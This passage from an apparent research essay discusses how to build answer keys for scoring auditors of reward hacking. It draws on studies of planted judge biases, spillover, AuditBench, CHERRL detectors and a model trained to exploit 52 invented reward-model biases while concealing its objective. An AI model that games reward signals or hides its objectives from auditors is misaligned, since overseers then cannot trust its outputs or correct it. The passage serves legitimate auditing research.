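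Links between behaviours can also form in the policy. When Beigi and colleagues trained a Hacker only to cheat on coding tasks, its sycophancy rose from 36% to 59%, although nothing had rewarded sycophancy. If a planted bias had this kind of effect, comparing the runs would show it, but rescoring edited answers might find no reward for the second behaviour.

Some preferences are hard to remove without losing something useful. Fein and colleagues could not reduce reward models' preference for agreeing with users who were wrong without reducing helpful agreement or causing other problems. Suppressing agreement in such a model would also remove part of its ability to judge quality.

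A similar problem arises with text edits when several features occur in the same sentence. Ravuru and Srivastava usually removed all the patterns in an example together and treated the resulting effect as an upper limit on what each pattern contributes. That limit holds if the patterns all change the probability in the same direction. If one raises it and another lowers it, removing both can hide the effect of each.

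A better approach is to remove two linked features separately and then together. Suppose the policy in the earlier example also writes extra sentences, and in 40% of answers those sentences contain the only confident phrase. The planted judge checks whether an answer contains at least one confident phrase.

| Removed | Cost, base judge | Cost, planted judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wording | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
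| Extra sentences | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The separate differences add up to 0.70 points, but the planted bias adds only 0.50. Removing the extra sentences takes the bonus away from 40% of the answers, and removing confident wording takes the same bonus away from those answers, so the sum counts it twice. If the experimenter removes confident wording first, then removing the extra sentences lowers the score by only another 0.05 points under either judge.

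The extra sentences therefore account for between 0 and 0.20 points of the planted reward, depending on the order of removal, and the experimenter should report that range. If no rewrite can remove one feature without the other, the experimenter can report only the figure for both together.

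## Deciding which behaviours count as ground truth and scoring auditors against them

Before scoring an auditor, the experimenter needs an answer key, which lists the behaviours that count as correct findings. If the key contains only the planted preference, which is the simplest choice, an auditor can report something true that isn't on the list, because the policy also learned from the judge's natural biases. Sheshadri and colleagues had this problem with AuditBench because they didn't remove the base model's existing quirks. They warn that auditors may find those as well, "complicating the win criteria".

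A longer key can solve this if the experimenter has evidence for every entry. No published study seems to give a full procedure for building one. The proposed scheme below combines the comparisons between runs with the edit test.

### Sorting behaviours into six labels

1. List the candidates: the planted features, everything in the baseline table, and anything that readers notice in answers from the trained policies.
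2. Measure how common each one is in the untrained policy, the base-judge runs and the planted runs. Use intervals that reflect variation between training runs, and choose in advance the smallest difference that matters.
3. Compare the base-judge runs with the untrained policy to find what develops without the plant.
4. Compare the planted runs with the base-judge runs to find what the plant changed.
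5. Edit each changed feature out of the answers and rescore them, to find out which judge rewards it.

| Label | What the runs show | What else the experimenter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Planted and exploited | The planted feature is more common in the planted runs, and the base-judge runs left it near its starting rate | Removing it costs more points under the planted judge |
| Planted but never learned | The planted feature is about equally common in the untrained policy and both sets of runs | A test showing that the planted judge does reward it |
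| Natural | The behaviour is about equally common in both sets of runs | An edit test, before claiming that the base judge rewards it |
| Natural and amplified | The base-judge runs made it more common, and the planted runs made it more common still | An edit test with both judges |
| Spillover | Nobody planted it, and it changed only in the planted runs | Removing it costs no more under the planted judge than under the base judge |
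| Undetermined | The intervals are compatible with more than one label | More runs, or a better way to separate the features |

The label "natural" covers habits the policy had before training and changes that almost any training would cause, as well as the judge's own biases. The edit test helps tell these apart.

A planted feature can also be classified as "natural and amplified" when the base-judge runs already made it more common, as with confident wording in the earlier example.

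To label a behaviour "planted but never learned", the experimenter needs the base-judge runs as well as the untrained policy. Otherwise, a planted bias that cancels an opposing natural bias could look as if the policy had never learned it. The two CHERRL settings without hacking probably belong under this label.

Sometimes the edit test shows that the planted judge gives extra points for a feature that looked like spillover, which means the plant is broader than intended. The experimenter should then correct the description of the plant instead of adding a spillover entry.

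The invented figures below show all six labels. The experimenter has planted bonuses for two phrases, "with that in mind" and "may your garden flourish".

| Behaviour | Untrained | Base-judge runs | Planted runs | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "With that in mind" | 8% | 9% | 70% | Planted and exploited |
| "May your garden flourish" | 0% | 0% | 0% | Planted but never learned |
| Repeating the question first | 12% | 45% | 46% | Natural |
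| More than 300 words | 15% | 30% | 55% | Natural and amplified |
| Ending with a recommendation | 10% | 11% | 48% | Spillover |
| Invented citations | 4% | 9% | 16% | Undetermined |

The policy uses "with that in mind" to introduce a recommendation, which explains the spillover. The status of invented citations is still undetermined because a single planted run produced most of them.

An auditor who sees only the policy's answers cannot find the garden phrase, because the policy never writes it. That entry should count only when the auditor can also test the judge.

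### CHERRL's detectors and the length reports

Wang and colleagues tested eight detectors on the six CHERRL runs in which the policy learned the planted preference. The detectors received the policy's answers and, in most cases, the combined score, but never the base score or the bonus. Each had to identify the training step where hacking began and describe the mechanism. Wang and colleagues compared the identified steps with their own reference steps but did not score the descriptions.

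The paper's own detector, RHDA, is an AI agent that searches the training logs for changes over time. With the better of two language models, it had a total error of 120 steps over the six runs. Four versions of Claude Code, a general coding agent, had total errors of 198 to 420 steps. Two simpler monitors, which checked 16 evenly spaced steps, missed the hacking in three runs.

The detectors' descriptions often didn't match the planted bias. In the three runs with a planted preference for particular words or blessing phrases, the detectors raised 20 alerts. Eleven of those alerts mentioned length, padding or formatting, and only three of the 11 also cited the planted word or phrase. In the run with blessing phrases, four of the six detectors that raised an alert attributed the hacking to padding, verbosity or formatting.

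A detector could also identify the right onset step but the wrong mechanism. When the planted bias was self-praise in medical answers, RHDA with its second language model placed the onset at step 459, one step before the reference, but described the mechanism as a format template.

In the same run, Claude Code with the Haiku model reported "length_inflation" starting at step 158. Both the mechanism and the step are wrong when compared with the planted answer, which has a reference step of 460. But self-praise was probably still rare at step 158, so the policy was training on nearly the same scores the base judge would have given. If the base judge favours long answers, the policy could well have been lengthening its answers by then.

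The report doesn't look like a random error either. Across four runs, including this one, the variance of this detector's estimates between repeated trials averaged 184, so the standard deviation in this run was at most about 27 steps, far less than the 302-step gap. The detector could still have made the same mistake repeatedly.

The logs of the planted run cannot show whether the answers would have grown longer without the plant, because spillover from the plant could also have lengthened them. Only a base-judge run can show that, and Wang and colleagues report only benchmark scores for theirs, so the length report remains undetermined.

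This one label has a large effect on the ranking. The run accounts for 302 of the 420 steps in the Haiku version's total error. Without it, the total is 118 steps, compared with 114 for the better version of RHDA, and the Haiku version would move from last to second among the six detectors that found hacking in every run.

Wang and colleagues tested the detectors only on runs with planted hacking, so nobody knows how often the detectors would raise an alert on a base-judge run. Testing them on base-judge runs would measure this and suggest natural behaviours to add to the key.

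### An alarm that kept coming back

*Distill to Detect* gives a clearer case of auditors reporting a bias that nobody had planted. The researchers trained language models to prefer owls or the soft drink Fanta, then had AI auditors question the models. In about 25% of sessions, the auditor reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy, and in about 60% of those sessions, this was its only conclusion.

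The researchers say that a single positive session could reflect a real hidden bias, a harmless tendency of the model, or an accident of that conversation. They therefore report the share of sessions that name the planted preference, rather than flagging a model whenever any one session reports a bias. If each of 30 independent sessions had a 25% chance of naming nuclear energy, that rule would flag the model more than 99.9% of the time.

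Counting how many sessions produce a finding makes one-off accidents matter less, but it can't show where a repeated finding comes from. Before the researchers amplified the planted preferences, one of their two auditors named owls in only 13% of sessions and Fanta in 17%. The nuclear-energy finding was more common than either, so an experimenter who trusted the most frequent finding could have chosen the wrong one.

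The report appeared with both the owl and the Fanta models, which suggests a shared cause, such as the language model they were built on or the auditor's tendencies. If auditing the original model in the same way produces the report just as often, the planting did not cause it. Asking the original model directly about energy could then show whether it has the preference or the auditor reported one that doesn't exist. The paper doesn't describe either test.

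Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model to scan 11,060 AuditBench audit transcripts for behaviours they had not planted. The only reproducible one was that some models continued past the end of their answer and wrote the user's next message. A targeted search found this in 20% of transcripts. They traced it to one training method, which accounted for all but five of the 2,240 cases.

The base model never did this, and neither did the model the researchers checked that had learned the same hidden behaviour by another method. The cause was a bug in the training data, where an average of 11% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. After they corrected the data and retrained, the rate in the worst model fell from 66% to less than 1%. The other behaviours the scan flagged appeared in under 1% of about 17,000 new samples, so they were probably sampling accidents.

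In a planted-judge experiment, a bug that affected only the planted runs would look like spillover, so the experimenter should check for mistakes in the planting before labelling a behaviour as spillover. A reported behaviour should go on the key only if it also appears in new answers, and its label should come from comparing the runs.

### A model taught 52 invented biases

In 2025, Marks and colleagues built a model for an auditing game with a much longer list of planted behaviours. They trained it on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate. They also trained it to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified the objective.

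Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B in three stages:

1. The model trains on the documents about the 52 biases.
2. It writes six answers to each prompt. A language model counts how many of the invented biases each answer exploits, and training makes the two highest-scoring answers more likely than the two lowest-scoring ones.
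3. The model trains on attempts to make it confess, learning to prefer answers that conceal its objective.

The researchers kept five biases out of the second stage. The model had read about these biases, but the researchers removed examples in which it exploited one or could have. They then tested all five, along with five of the 46 trained biases, with 100 prompts per bias.

The second stage made the model exploit both the trained and the held-out biases more often, and the third stage left the rates about the same. The held-out biases therefore belong in the answer key even though the second stage never rewarded them. They resemble spillover, except that the experimenter chose them in advance and the documents link them to the rewarded biases.

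Whether the held-out biases count as ground truth depends on the training method. When the researchers trained the model only to imitate high-scoring answers, it exploited the trained biases more often than after the first stage, but the held-out ones less often. They suspect their filter missed some examples where the answer could have exploited a held-out bias but didn't. Imitating those examples would teach the model not to exploit those biases.

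The researchers did not test the other 41 trained biases individually. Under the proposed scheme, each remains undetermined until someone measures it, because training a model on a bias does not guarantee that the model learned it.

Each rate should also be compared with the original Llama model's, since some of the invented biases are fairly ordinary habits, such as presenting a contrast as a list. AuditBench makes this comparison for its 14 hidden behaviours, and every trained model showed its own behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

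The auditing-game model differs from a policy trained on a planted judge because, in the replication's second stage, the score only counted invented biases and included no quality score from a base judge. Natural biases were therefore less able to affect the result, though some could still enter through the language model that did the counting. The model may also have learned to write longer answers, since these can fit more of the invented biases.

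### Why chocolate makes a cleaner key than length

A preference for chocolate in recipes, like a rare phrase, is easier to attribute to planting than a preference for length. Few models would add chocolate to onion soup unless trained to, whereas almost any training run changes length. *Distill to Detect* similarly uses Fanta because it was not already one of the base model's main preferences.

A planted bias towards chocolate is also hard to guess, whereas an auditor who reports "it favours long answers" for every model will often be right without examining any of them.

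*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) shows how clearly such a specific bias can stand out. The method gives the original and trained models the same ordinary text and finds the words that the trained model consistently scores higher as continuations than the original does. With the replicated auditing-game model, "Kotlin" (a programming language) ranked fifth and "chocolate" eighth. The method found words related to at least a third of the 52 biases.

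Some of those matches are much weaker than others. One match links the word "math" to an invented preference for reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult, but the word would fit many other hypotheses equally well. "JavaScript" identifies the right topic but not the bias, which is against semicolons. If the auditor had to name the preference itself, the share would be lower than a third.

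Specific biases are a less realistic test in other ways. The chocolate bias affects only recipes, while a length bias can affect almost every answer and overlaps with real quality. Finding the chocolate bias does not show that an auditor can tell useful detail from padding. Kocher and colleagues also report Minder and colleagues' objection that models trained on a narrow topic are unrealistically easy to detect. Mixing in unrelated training data makes detection harder.

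Odd biases do occur in practice. OpenAI's reward signal favoured mentions of goblins, and a leading reward model favoured triple spaces between words. A reasonable approach is to test auditors on an odd preference first, then on a common one such as length, running the base judge enough times to measure how much of the preference it already has.

### Scoring the same auditor with two keys

Suppose an auditor examines the policy with the two planted phrases and reports six behaviours:

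| Report | Planted-only key | Full key |
|---|---|---|
| Uses "with that in mind" | Correct | Correct |
| Writes more than 300 words | Wrong | Correct |
| Ends with a recommendation | Wrong | Correct |
| Invents citations | Wrong | Undetermined |
| Flatters the user | Wrong | Wrong |
| Uses tables | Wrong | Wrong |

Precision is the share of reports that are correct. With the planted-only key, it is one in six, or 17%. With the full key and the undetermined report left out, it is three in five, or 60%. Counting that report as wrong gives 50%, and counting it as correct gives 67%.

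A second auditor reports only the planted phrase and flattery, and has 50% precision with either key. It looks far more precise than the first auditor with the planted-only key, but slightly less precise with the full key. The full key also shows that the second auditor found only one of the four established behaviours an auditor could find in the policy's answers, while the first found three.

Experimenters should report both figures. The planted-only figure shows how many of an auditor's reports concern the known flaw. The full-key figure shows how many are true, including those about natural biases and spillover. A large gap between the two means that many of the auditor's apparent false alarms were real behaviours.

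Generic guesses are more likely to count as correct under the full key, so the experimenter should also score a fixed list of common biases written without looking at the policy. If the list is length, flattery, confidence, numbered lists and invented citations, only length is correct in this example. With citations again left out, the list scores one out of four, or 25%, and an auditor should do clearly better.

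AuditBench's scoring rule doesn't measure precision. It requires only one match and doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so both of these auditors would score equally well. That is reasonable for comparing how well different tools help an auditor find a known flaw, but less useful for predicting how much time a developer would waste on false reports.

In this example, the claim "The policy ends its answers with recommendations" is correct, but "The judge rewards recommendations" is wrong, because the recommendations are spillover and neither judge gives points for them. Auditors should state whether each claim is about the policy or the judge, and the experimenter should score the two kinds separately.

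An auditor may also report a real behaviour that nobody listed. Someone who doesn't know which auditor reported it should measure it in all the runs and give it a label. The experimenter can then add it to the full key and rescore every auditor, so the auditor who found it isn't the only one to benefit.
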